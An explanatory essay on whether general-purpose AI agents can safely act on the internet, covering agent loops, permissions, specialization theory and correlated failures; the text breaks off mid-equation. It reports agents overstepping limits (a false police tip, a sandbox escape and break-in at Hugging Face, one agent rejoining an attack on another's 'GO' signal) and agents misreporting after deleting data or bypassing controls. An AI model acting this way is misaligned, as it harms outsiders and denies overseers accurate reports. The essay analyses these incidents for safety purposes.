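# Can a single general-purpose AI model be safely connected to the internet and allowed to act?

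## What it means to connect a general-purpose model to the internet

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained model that people use for many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, translating contracts, writing software and explaining tax forms. Its developer can also put it inside a program that operates a browser, an email account or a command line. The model can then take actions, such as buying a ticket, as well as write text for someone to read. Large companies now offer such products to the public. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (2026), von Thun lists Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet, SpaceX's Grok Bot, Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot, which he describes as buying products, sending emails and making reservations for their users.

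People disagree about whether a general-purpose model can be safely connected to the internet and allowed to act. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because "general", "autonomous" and "connected to the internet" can each mean several quite different arrangements.

### From prediction to action

Developers train these models in stages, starting with pre-training. A neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, processes billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet. For text, the network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. After weeks or months, the model has broad information but isn't specialized for any particular task.

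In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model produces an answer or a series of actions, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes rewards based on people's preferences from rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code works. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that the method suits systems that act because it can train a model in when to gather information, when to act and how to recover from a mistake many steps into a task. Its weakness is that a reward covers only what the scorer measures. If a training exercise rewards the appearance of a confirmation page, a booking for the wrong date scores as high as one for the right date.

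Both kinds of training shape a distribution, meaning how likely each situation is in the data, or how likely the model is to give each response to a situation. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training and those it meets in use. For example, an airline might redesign its payment page, or a hotel's site might include a question that was in no training example. Xu describes how errors compound in models that learn by copying expert demonstrations. A small deviation leads the model to a state the experts never visited, where it has no guidance and makes further errors. One remedy is to let the model run, collect the situations it ends up in, and have experts demonstrate the right action for each. This helps, but it can't cover every page on the web.

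Ask a model on its own to plan a trip and it writes an itinerary, which a person then has to book. A system that stops there, giving answers or designs for people to act on, is tool AI. An agent is a model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and continues until it judges the task done. A surrounding program, the scaffolding, supplies the loop and the tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as a search, a payment or a command line. (The vocabulary is unfortunate. Tool AI does not act, and an agent acts through tools.)

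Suppose the request is for a return flight to Lisbon next Friday, under €300. In Xu's version of the loop, one round goes like this:

1. The program collects an observation, here the text of an airline's results page.
2. It retrieves from memory whatever bears on that page, such as the traveller's name as the passport has it, or a dislike of early departures.
3. The model proposes an action: select the 11:40 flight.
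4. A checker tests the proposal. Is the price under €300? Does this step spend money, and has the traveller approved that?
5. The program executes the action, and the airline's site changes in response.
6. The program writes the result to memory and starts again from the new page.

Xu writes the third step as $\tilde{a}_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$. At round $t$, the model $\pi_\theta$ takes the observation $o_t$ and the memory $m_t$, and the proposed action $\tilde{a}_t$ is drawn at random from a distribution over possible actions. The same request may therefore lead to a different flight tomorrow, even if the airline's page has not changed. A long task also requires many draws. If each step were right 99% of the time and the agent never recovered from an error, a fifty-step booking would succeed only about 60% of the time. Real agents do recover from errors, so this is a worst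 case, but it suggests why long tasks are harder to trust than single answers.

### What the connection permits

Live internet access connects a model to real websites and services rather than saved copies. It consists of several permissions, though people often discuss it as one. An agent that only reads pages may pick up false or hostile text, but it changes little on the sites it visits. An agent that submits forms sends information that a stranger may act on. An agent with access to a person's accounts acts under that person's name and may spend their money. Permission to run code can include all the others, because a program with a network connection can fetch pages, submit forms and log in. A rule against purchases in the browser does little if the agent can also use the command line.

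Ordinary errands require more access than one might expect. In a debate recorded in Open to Debate's *Transcript*, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, gave the example of a birthday party. To book it and invite the guests, an agent needs the user's contacts, a credit card, control of the browser and perhaps the calendar.

An incident from July 2026 shows how easily a gap opens between these permissions. Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as saying that the instructions ruled out logging in, new accounts, personal data, purchases, and anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. On a Philadelphia police page, the model submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The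 Los Angeles Times's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped just before submission.

### Generality, autonomy and access

Generality is how many kinds of task a system can take on. Autonomy is how many steps the system takes before a person decides anything. Access is the set of systems, data and accounts it can reach and change. The three often increase together in commercial products, which makes it easy to blame one for the effects of another.

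*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores four systems on scales from 0 to 5. Its closest measure to access is "efficacy", which combines how much a system can change in its setting with how much that setting matters to people.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 1 | 3 | 1 |
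| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 |

AlphaGo has autonomy without breadth or access. It chooses every move itself, but it only plays Go and affects nothing beyond the board. ChatGPT-3.5 is broad, but it waits for a person at each turn and cannot act on anything outside the conversation. The table has no system with high access alone, though such systems are common in offices. A payroll program, for example, can empty a company's bank account, but it does only one job and runs only when a clerk starts it.

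Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale fits web agents badly. It sorts settings into simulated, mediated (effects pass through a person) and physical (the system handles tangible objects). An agent that pays by card on a website fits none of these, because the payment doesn't pass through a person and the agent handles no objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in the mediated setting, but note that it can also influence the world more directly. It is simpler to ask what an internet agent has access to.

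Autonomy matters for a different reason: it determines whether anyone is watching. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, says that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background while someone is chatting with it, but that the risk rises dramatically when that person sets it a long, difficult task and walks away.

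Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. Generality therefore depends mostly on the model, while access depends on the deployment. People often confuse narrow models with scoped agents, which are restricted in advance to stated tasks, tools and permissions. AlphaGo is a narrow model, and it could not write an email even if it were connected to a mailbox. The airline-reservation agent that Hong, She and colleagues (2026) describe in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* is a scoped agent. It can look up tickets and issue refunds, but it has no internet access and cannot run arbitrary code. The models they put inside such agents were GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are about as general as models get. A scoped agent may look as narrow as AlphaGo from the outside, but if there is a gap in its restrictions,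 a general model can do far more with it than a narrow one could. Companies use general models because they can also make sense of customer problems that no designer foresaw.

The term "general-purpose" is imprecise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. The debate over internet access is about the language models that run assistants and coding agents.

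### Training, testing and products

A developer may connect a model to the internet at three points in its life, and the risks differ.

During reinforcement learning, the model acts on a simulation, saved pages or the real web. Behavior that earns reward there changes the model's weights, so a trick that worked on one website can later turn up in unrelated work for any customer.

Testing does not normally change a model's weights, but testers deliberately create unusual conditions. They usually work in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems. To measure a model's hacking ability, they may also run it without the safeguards of a released product. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access in one test that summer, while in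 other tests a misconfigured environment had left the connection open. A sandbox can also fail, as when OpenAI's agents escaped one in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

Products run with safeguards switched on and can access other people's property. According to Blaze Media's *What exactly are AI agents, and how much can you trust them?*, OpenAI's dots work with more than 4,000 apps from their own cloud computer and browser, and Google's agent can, with permission, pay bills by logging in with the user's saved passwords. Meta's Muse carries out multi-step tasks and checks in only when it needs approval for something big. Applying a test incident to a product therefore requires accounting for two differences, since the test lacked the safeguards and probably didn't involve anyone's bank card.

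### What "safely" could mean

In the strictest sense, "safely" means that serious harm does not happen. For an agent, this requires making certain actions impossible, regardless of what the model proposes or who is trying to trick it. Hong and colleagues argue that companies need this where a single leaked patient database or irreversible transaction would do severe harm. They also argue that training cannot provide it, because a probabilistic model offers no guarantee.

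A looser reading of "safely" accepts some rate of harm, as people do with cars. By that measure, there has been progress. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs that violated a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. A 20% violation rate would still be unacceptable for an airline, though newer models may do better. But even a low rate can produce many harms when use is heavy. At ten million tasks a day, one harmful action per 100,000 tasks means 100 harmful actions a day. It also matters whether the people at risk agreed to it. Someone who installs an assistant accepts a risk to her own inbox, but assistants can also affect people who installed nothing, such as the Philadelphia police.

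"Safely" could also mean that someone notices the harm and can reverse it. Xu ranks actions by how easily they can be reversed, from read-only queries to payments and software deployments, and proposes that the loop require extra checks or a person's consent before irreversible ones. This standard depends heavily on detection. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer at the security firm NormCyber, told ITPro that an agent will sometimes delete data or bypass a control and then, in some cases, report that everything went fine.

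How we judge the false murder tip depends on the reading. It did no serious harm, because the police site marked it as spam and no detective saw it. A rate can hardly be estimated from a single event. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. That would be a long delay if the next false tip went to a site without a spam filter.

### The positions

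Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, wants current agents withdrawn until someone can fix them, like cars with defective brakes. Other critics think no single trained model can behave safely across every real-world task, and want developers to build many bounded services instead. Hong and colleagues would keep the general model but use it inside single-purpose agents, with ordinary software blocking forbidden actions. Whittaker argues that people should not trust agents with their information while the designs behind them undermine the security of everything they touch. Anthropic is keeping its general models on the market while it tightens its sandboxes and monitoring and repairs flawed training exercises. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and opposed Whittaker in the debate, thinks people will learn to improve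 agents by using them. Some developers argue that the most valuable work, especially in software, requires long unsupervised runs with wide access, so an agent limited to a short list of tools could not do it.

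## Whether one trained model can fit every real-world task

Some critics think general-purpose agents have a problem that better testing won't fix. They argue that training fits one set of weights to a mixture of tasks, some of which call for opposite behaviour in situations that look alike. For example, an agent should persist when it is hunting for a software bug, but not when it meets an access restriction on someone else's computer system. Because one set of weights yields only one distribution of responses to any given input, whatever tendencies the model ends up with must be wrong for some of the tasks. If people later use the model on a different mixture of tasks, it may be wrong far more often than its test results suggested.

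Several papers make parts of this argument, though mostly not about an agent that won't stop. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) concludes that "generality is intractable" and that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is a co-author. The paper argues that a system that spreads its effort over many tasks will perform worse than one that concentrates on a single task. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) questions whether generality is even desirable, given its effects on security and on outsiders' ability to audit a system.

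A popular objection is that the world is "too big and too various" for reinforcement learning to work outside constrained settings such as 2D video games. Brown's *Screaming in a windowless van* relays this argument from a practitioner who writes as "Sam at apperceptive". The more situations a system can meet, the more trial and error it needs before its behaviour becomes stable. That was a fair worry about systems that learned everything this way, but today's agents start from a pre-trained model that can already make sense of a web page, so they have much less to learn through reinforcement learning. More data alone might not resolve conflicts between tasks, which are a separate problem.

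### An example with two tasks

In this invented example, an agent works on two kinds of task, and in both it sometimes receives the message "access blocked". In task A, someone has asked it to find a public report and one site refuses the connection, so it should look for another copy. In task B, it is working on a company's file system and reaches a folder whose owner has shut it out, so it should stop. The training data is 90% task A and 10% task B.

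Suppose first that nothing tells the two tasks apart. The agent can then only choose a probability $p$ of pressing on whenever it meets the message. If $q$ is the share of B tasks, its error rate is

$$\text{error} = (1-q)(1-p) + qp.$$

The first term counts the A tasks the agent wrongly abandons, and the second counts the B tasks where it wrongly presses on. In training, $q = 0.1$ and the error rate is $0.9 - 0.8p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$, so the best policy is to always press on, and it errs 10% of the time. If people then use the agent on an even mixture of A and B tasks, $q = 0.5$ and the terms in $p$ cancel, so every policy errs 50% of the time. Retraining can't help, because the agent lacks the information it needs to tell the two kinds of task apart.

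Wrongly pressing on may be worse than wrongly stopping. If wrongly stopping does one unit of harm and wrongly pressing on does $c$ units, then on the training mixture always pressing on does an average of $0.1c$ units of harm per task and always stopping does 0.9, so always stopping is better once $c$ exceeds 9. But an agent that always stops abandons every A task that meets a block, so people would look for a different agent even though this one would be safe.

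Now suppose that the context identifies the task, because the agent can read the request it received, the address it is working at and any instructions from the company. The inputs in A and B then differ, so one model with a single set of weights can learn to continue in A and stop in B without errors in either, whatever the mixture.

Real context is rarely that clear. Suppose instead that a cue identifies the task correctly in 95% of cases, or that a weaker one does so in 85%, and that each cue is equally accurate for every task.

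| Policy | Error rate in training (90% A) | Error rate in use (50% A) |
|---|---|---|
| Always press on | 10% | 50% |
| Always stop | 90% | 50% |
| Follow the 95% cue | 5% | 5% |
| Follow the 85% cue | 15% | 15% |

With these numbers, following a cue reduces training errors only if the cue is right more than 90% of the time, so the 95% cue is worth learning but the 85% cue isn't. A model that minimizes its training errors will ignore the weaker cue and always press on. In use, it will then err on half the tasks, when following the cue would have reduced that to 15%. A lopsided training mixture can therefore teach a model to ignore a warning that it is able to read. Developers can counter this by adding more B tasks to training or by penalizing wrongful persistence more heavily, provided they know that task B exists.

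A specialist for B would also do well. It always stops, which is always right as long as it gets only B tasks. But a person or program has to route those tasks to it. A program that receives only the words "access blocked" has the same problem as the single model, and one that relies on the 95% cue sends 5% of tasks to the wrong specialist. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, argues for systems of deliberately limited agents. It warns that if coordinating the specialists takes a fully general agent with access to all the information and tools, the design has brought back the single powerful system at a higher level. The paper suggests routers with narrow mandates, several routers that check one another, and escalation to people when the choice affects safety.

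Specialized models have an advantage when a person chooses which one to use. An employee who opens the payroll assistant instead of the research assistant has already identified the task, using knowledge that never appears in an error message. But the employee could give a general model the same knowledge through an instruction or a setting. The outcome depends on whether the model receives that knowledge and acts on it.

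So the argument is correct only where the model's input does not distinguish the tasks. Some situations on the internet meet this condition and others do not. Websites often refuse a request without giving a reason, so the agent may be unable to tell a technical fault from an owner's decision. In other cases the model has the information it needs and still acts wrongly. For example, Anthropic's model was on a police department's page when it sent a false tip about a murder. The model could apparently identify the situation but had not learned the right behaviour for it, which training can in principle correct.

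### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Goldfeder and colleagues rest part of their case on a "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns procedures that search for a good solution by trying candidates one after another. For any two such procedures $a_1$ and $a_2$ that never try the same candidate twice,

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2),$$

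where $d$ is the sequence of scores after $m$ tries, and the sum runs over every possible problem $f$. Averaged over all problems, then, no procedure does better than any other, including random guessing. Wolpert proved a similar result for learning from examples.

For example, suppose that on each of three websites, the right response to a block is either to press on or to stop. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible sets of right answers. A model is told the answers for the first two sites and must guess the third. Two of the eight sets match what it was told, and they differ on the third site. If all eight sets are equally likely, any method of guessing is right half the time, so a large neural network does no better than a coin flip.

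The theorem depends on counting all worlds equally. Most of those worlds have no pattern, so a learner that looks for patterns gains nothing there. Real websites resemble one another because people built them for other people to use. Goldfeder and colleagues correctly conclude that gains in performance require assumptions about the class of problems. One such assumption is that humans made the web, and a broad model can use that assumption.

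The theorem does not favour specialists either. A specialist beats a generalist on its own task when its assumptions fit that task, but across all possible problems it does no better than the coin. The theorem also does not limit how many behaviours one model can hold. Each of the eight worlds has a perfect policy, which is a table with three entries. The difficulty is working out the third entry without having seen it. Splitting the model into three would not remove this limit on what anyone can infer about new situations.

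Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of energy. A finite amount divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This defeats any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable, which is the definition they are attacking at that point. They make a related point about planning, where the worst cases are intractable but a specialist can restrict the situations it handles enough to avoid them. But a company that sells an assistant only needs it to handle bookings, emails, spreadsheets and code, a large collection of tasks with a great deal in common.

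Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has made this sort of objection. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he says they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the human brain is general in that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They answer that people never have enough of these, and that we feel general only because we can't perceive our own blind spots. They may well be right about people, but that doesn't settle much about internet agents. Even by their account, a specialized creature can learn to do a wide range of useful things, and nobody concludes that each office worker should be allowed only one task.

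### Interference and shared learning

A second technical argument is that training a model on one task can make it worse at another. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients for two tasks, meaning the directions in which each task's error rises fastest. A small step of size $\eta$ against $g_A$, which reduces the error on task A, changes the error on task B by about $-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$. Training on A therefore improves B if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and worsens it if they point in opposing directions. Researchers call the harmful case negative transfer, and Goldfeder and colleagues attribute it to tasks that compete for space in the model or pull the weights in conflicting directions. In the "access blocked" example without any cue, the two tasks pull the weights in exactly opposite directions, and training favors A because it has nine times as many examples.

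Engineers have a partial remedy in mixture-of-experts models, where a small learned component sends each piece of the input to one or a few groups of weights and the other groups stay idle. Goldfeder and colleagues see engineers' use of this design as an admission that uniform sharing doesn't work, since the model succeeds by specializing internally. They say a single system could match a protein-folding specialist if it recovers specialization in this way. This concedes a lot, because if routing inside one model counts as specialization, then one trained model can do many different jobs well, and the dispute is now about how to build it.

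Internal and external specialization affect safety differently, though. A company can give a separate payroll agent its own permissions, test it on payroll alone and switch it off without affecting anything else. It can't readily do that with a group of weights inside a larger model. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine distinguish the two by calling a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks, however specialized its parts may be.

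Sharing can also help, sometimes surprisingly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge a statistical argument for pooling, known as Stein's paradox. Suppose you measure $k$ unrelated quantities, say the price of wheat, the height of a tree and the length of a queue, each with random error of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement $x_i$. If $k$ is at least 3, the combined estimate

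$$\hat{\theta}_i = \left(1 - \frac{k-2}{\sum_j x_j^2}\right) x_i$$

has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. It uses all the measurements to shrink each one a little towards zero. The wheat and the tree have nothing to do with each other, and pooling them still reduces the total error.

The guarantee is for the total, so an individual quantity that lies far from the others can come out worse, because the formula pulls it the wrong way. The analogy with AI models is loose, but critics have much the same worry about rare tasks. A developer who pools everything may improve the average while doing worse on the unusual task where a mistake does serious harm. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also object that pooling may take far more computing and that the theory assumes all the data is safe to learn from. In practice, a general learner can combine scattered facts to identify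 a person, and anyone who plants false data in one part of the pool can affect what the model does elsewhere.

The most direct impossibility claim rests on that second objection. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue that high accuracy seems to require memorizing huge datasets, and that users produce much of that data, with private information and fake accounts mixed in. They survey mathematical lower bounds, which give the minimum error any method must have under given conditions, and argue that these bounds make a compelling case against models being both highly accurate and strongly secure when the data is very varied.

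Security here means resisting planted data (poisoning) and protecting private information. Both matter greatly for a model that reads the open web, but they are different from obeying access limits, such as staying out of a locked folder. The result is also about guarantees, and a model with no guarantee against poisoning may still behave well nearly all the time. That would be enough for someone who accepts some rate of harm, but not for a hospital.

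### Gato and what it demonstrated

DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced Gato, a single neural network that used the same weights to chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It had the same architecture as a language model. Gato represented text, images, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints as tokens in one sequence, and predicted the next token. The context determined whether it produced a word, a button press or a joint movement.

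DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks, and it achieved more than half of an expert's score on over 450 of them. Gato is outdated now, but it refuted a crude version of the argument that one model can't fit every task. The same set of weights could chat and move a robot arm, which require completely different outputs.

Gato's tasks were easy to tell apart, however. An Atari screen looks nothing like a camera view of coloured blocks, so the context identified the task almost perfectly. Gato is therefore evidence about only the favourable case in the "access blocked" example. Half of an expert's score also leaves plenty of room for a specialist to do better. The scores measured competence, not whether an agent checks that it has permission to act, which playing a video game never requires.

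### What a general agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent can't become good at many long tasks through habits alone, without a model of its surroundings.

Their environment is a finite set of states. In each state $s$ the agent picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent. So $\delta = 0$ means perfect play, and $\delta = 0.5$ means succeeding at least half as often as the best agent would. Richens and colleagues showed that anyone who can query such an agent with different goals can work out an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$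 of how the environment behaves, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. A competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choice shows which event is more probable. The probabilities can be estimated from enough such choices. The agent's behaviour must therefore contain a predictive model of its world, however the agent was designed or trained.

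For an event with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent that can handle goals with 51 steps, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the bound rises to about 0.14. For an event with probability 0.01, the perfect agent's bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that such an agent could be badly wrong about rare events and still be competent overall. This matters for a web agent because the rare event may be one that empties an account.

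The researchers also ran the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumptions did not hold. They still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalize to a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, which supports the view that such an agent won't be built soon. But their proof only requires the agent to be competent at a fairly small set of simple goals. An agent that masters the right few tasks has, in principle, the knowledge to plan for any other task in the same environment. This counts against the idea that a model must practise every task before it can do it.

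The theorem assumes that the environment doesn't change over time and that the agent can observe all of it. The web satisfies neither condition. For example, an agent often can't observe whether a block is a fault or reflects an owner's wishes. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action, because they need no such model. And it doesn't prove that an agent uses its model to plan.

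A world model lets an agent predict what will happen if it gets past a block, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should try. In the theorem, the agent is given its goals. An agent could understand its surroundings perfectly and still bypass every block, if its goals or training favoured that. This may be a problem in practice, since there is some evidence that safe behaviour carries over to new tasks less well than competence does.

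By combining their theorem with an earlier one, Richens and colleagues found that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to a new environment than to pursue a new goal in a familiar one. It has to know what causes what, not just what tends to occur together. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent tuned on Delta's booking site, which should also cope with Frontier's, where the prices, seat selection and payment steps all work differently. The paper lists guarantees of this as an open problem, including ones as modest as completing a booking without help on at least 80% of airline websites.

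Zhang and colleagues also distinguish a general framework from a general agent. A general framework is a way of building agents that works in many fields, provided that developers supply training data for each one. A general agent is a single agent that works across those fields, including ones absent from its tuning data. A general framework's success fits the specialists' view at least as well as it fits the idea of a general agent, though people often treat it as evidence for the latter.

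### Whether a language model can question its task

A philosophical version of the argument holds that no amount of context would be enough. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) describes language models as "plot extenders" that continue whatever story the preceding text has started. In the paper's view, a model whose plan keeps failing can't step back, as a person can, and ask whether the plan made sense in the first place. It can only treat each failure as the next event in the story and can't experience the story itself as absurd.

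Archer and Suhendra compare this with a chess engine, which never detects that a game is pointless. Nobody worries about that, because the engine works in a closed world with a fixed goal and only legal positions. Language models, they argue, now act in the open world but can't reconsider their plans in response to what happens there. They conclude that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they had reached the limits of their generality rather than gone rogue. In their view, tools or a body wouldn't help by themselves, because the model would interpret the new information as part of the same story. By this account, a person may take the "access blocked" message as a reason to reconsider, while the model treats it as an obstacle in a story about getting in.

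The best reply to this argument is in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), though it was not written as a reply. Farrell and Shalizi accept much of the same picture, describing agents as animated storybooks built out of compressed human writing. But they stress that an agent gives commands to other programs, gets real results back and works those results into its story. For example, a mathematical proof either passes the checking program or doesn't. The world can therefore correct the agent's story, at least in this sense.

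Human writing also includes many stories in which someone stops, has doubts or refuses an order, and a model that extends plots can extend one of those. Farrell and Shalizi mention an agent in the Hugging Face attack that apparently paused after realizing what it was taking part in. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent rejoined the attack. The pause would be hard to explain if a language model could never depart from the plan it was given. Archer and Suhendra could fairly say that the pause was shallow and ended when the agent was given a new line of plot to follow.

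The weakness of their position is that they could say this about almost any example. If an agent stops and asks for permission, they could describe that too as the continuation of a story about a careful assistant. It is hard to think of any behaviour that would count against the claim. For safety, the behaviour is what matters. An agent that reliably stops at the locked folder protects the folder, even if it never took responsibility for its plan in the philosophical sense. How reliable it is under pressure remains an open question, and the agent that rejoined the attack suggests that one message can undo a good decision.

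The argument also supports specialised models less than it may seem to. A language model tuned for payroll still works by continuing the story its input sets up, just as a general one does. It is safer only because it meets fewer unexpected situations and can do less when it misreads one.

### When many deployments share one model

Even a model that fits its tasks well will sometimes fail, and sharing it among organizations changes how the failures are spread. Suppose 100 organizations each run an agent that fails on 1% of inputs. If each agent receives one input, the expected number of failures is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, whether or not the organizations share a model.

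If the failures are independent, the number of failures stays close to the average of one per round. There is a 37% chance of no failures and about a 0.3% chance of five or more. The chance that all 100 fail together is $0.01^{100}$, which is effectively zero. Suppose instead that all 100 use the same model and receive the same input, so that they fail on exactly the same 1%. Then nothing goes wrong in 99% of rounds, and all 100 fail at once in the other 1%. The standard deviation rises from about 1 failure to about 10.

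Whether this is worse depends on what the failures do. If each one only costs a customer €50, the total is the same in the long run. But if every airline's booking system goes down at once, travellers can't switch to another airline as they could if only one had failed. Hyland and colleagues call single large systems "a central point of failure" for this kind of reason. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine cite an example from ordinary computing, the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email service. The attackers compromised particular US institutions, but the break-in may have endangered all of Microsoft's customers, including those who used only some of its connected services.

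A shared model will rarely fail everywhere at once by accident, because agents in 100 organizations read different emails and visit different pages. But an attacker who finds one text that misleads the model can plant it where all 100 agents will read it. If the organizations instead used 100 models that fail on unrelated inputs, a text picked at random from those that mislead one model would, on average, mislead only about one of the other 99. Once an attacker chooses the inputs, the expected number of failures is therefore no longer equal, but higher with the shared model.

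Sharing a model also has benefits. A fault that appears in 100 places is easier to notice, and the developer can fix it for everyone at once, whereas 100 small developers might each miss a fault in their own model for years.

Separate models reduce the risk only as far as their failures really differ. If any two deployments have a correlation of $\rho$ between their failures, the standard deviation of the total is

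$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)},$$

with $n = 100$ and $p = 0.01$ here. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it from about 1 to about 3.3. A hundred specialists that developers have tuned from the same pre-trained model could easily have that much in common, since each of them would start with the same weights and the same blind spots.

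## A test of whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks

Developers can train an agent on only some of the tasks that users will later give it, and an agent that is competent at the others may not do them safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, using a theorem and three experiments. Their agents learned to copy a teacher on some tasks and then faced new ones. On the practised tasks, a safe teacher was about as easy to copy as one that ignored safety. On the new tasks, agents with the safe teacher strayed much further from what their teacher would have done than the other agents did. The researchers conclude that part of the cause lies in safety itself, and that better training methods may not remove it.

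### Safe and indifferent teachers

The researchers use imitation learning, in which a teacher demonstrates a set of training tasks and the training program adjusts the student until its actions match the teacher's. They then give the student new tasks and compare its actions with the teacher's. They do this once with a teacher that takes safety into account and once with a teacher that only tries to complete the task. The second teacher, which the paper calls "unsafe", is indifferent to safety.

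This framework divides safety into risk avoidance and risk handling. Risk avoidance means never entering a fixed set of banned states, as a drone must stay out of restricted airspace. Risk handling means keeping performance from dropping much when the agent faces a disturbance it can't avoid, such as a gust of wind or a phishing email. These disturbances come from a specified set and change how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

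Slutzky and colleagues measure imitation error, the distance between the student's action and the teacher's when both receive the same input. They don't compare rewards because acting safely can reduce reward. For instance, a drone that flies around restricted airspace arrives later than one that flies through it. Imitation error doesn't measure how often the student causes harm, though. It can be high because the student did something harmless that its teacher would not have done, and a student with no error may have copied a teacher that disregards safety.

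### How sharply the right behaviour changes

The theorem is about linear systems, which are among the simplest that anyone can control. Take a greenhouse with a heating and cooling unit. Let $x_t$ be the number of degrees by which the temperature misses its target in hour $t$, and let $u_t$ be the unit's effort, positive for heating and negative for cooling. Then

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + d w_t,$$

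where $w_t$ is the effect of the weather. With $a = 0.3$, 30% of any deviation remains an hour later if nobody does anything. With $b = 0.5$, one unit of heating raises the temperature by half a degree. Set $d = 1$.

Each hour adds a penalty of $q x_t^2 + r u_t^2$, where $q$ sets how heavily a deviation counts and $r$, here 1, sets how heavily effort counts. The task is defined by the value of $q$, which is high for orchids and can be low for stored potatoes. This is a narrow sense of "task", since the job is always to control the temperature and only the priorities change.

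The best controller for each task is $u_t = -k(q)\,x_t$, which applies $k(q)$ units of corrective effort for each degree of deviation. To handle every task, a student must learn the mapping from $q$ to $k$. The two teachers use different mappings.

The indifferent teacher minimizes the average cost, on the assumption that the weather is random and pushes equally in both directions. Its rule is

$$k_{\text{unsafe}}(q) = \frac{abP}{r + b^2P}, \qquad \text{where } P = q + \frac{a^2 r P}{r + b^2 P}.$$

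Here $P$ is the total cost that a deviation of one degree eventually causes under this rule.

The safe teacher minimizes the cost under the worst weather of a given total strength, a requirement that control engineers call $H_\infty$-robustness. In the greenhouse, the worst weather pushes the same way hour after hour. A steady push of one degree per hour makes the deviation settle at $1/(1 - a + bk)$ degrees, so the hourly cost is $(q + rk^2)/(1 - a + bk)^2$. The value of $k$ that makes this smallest is

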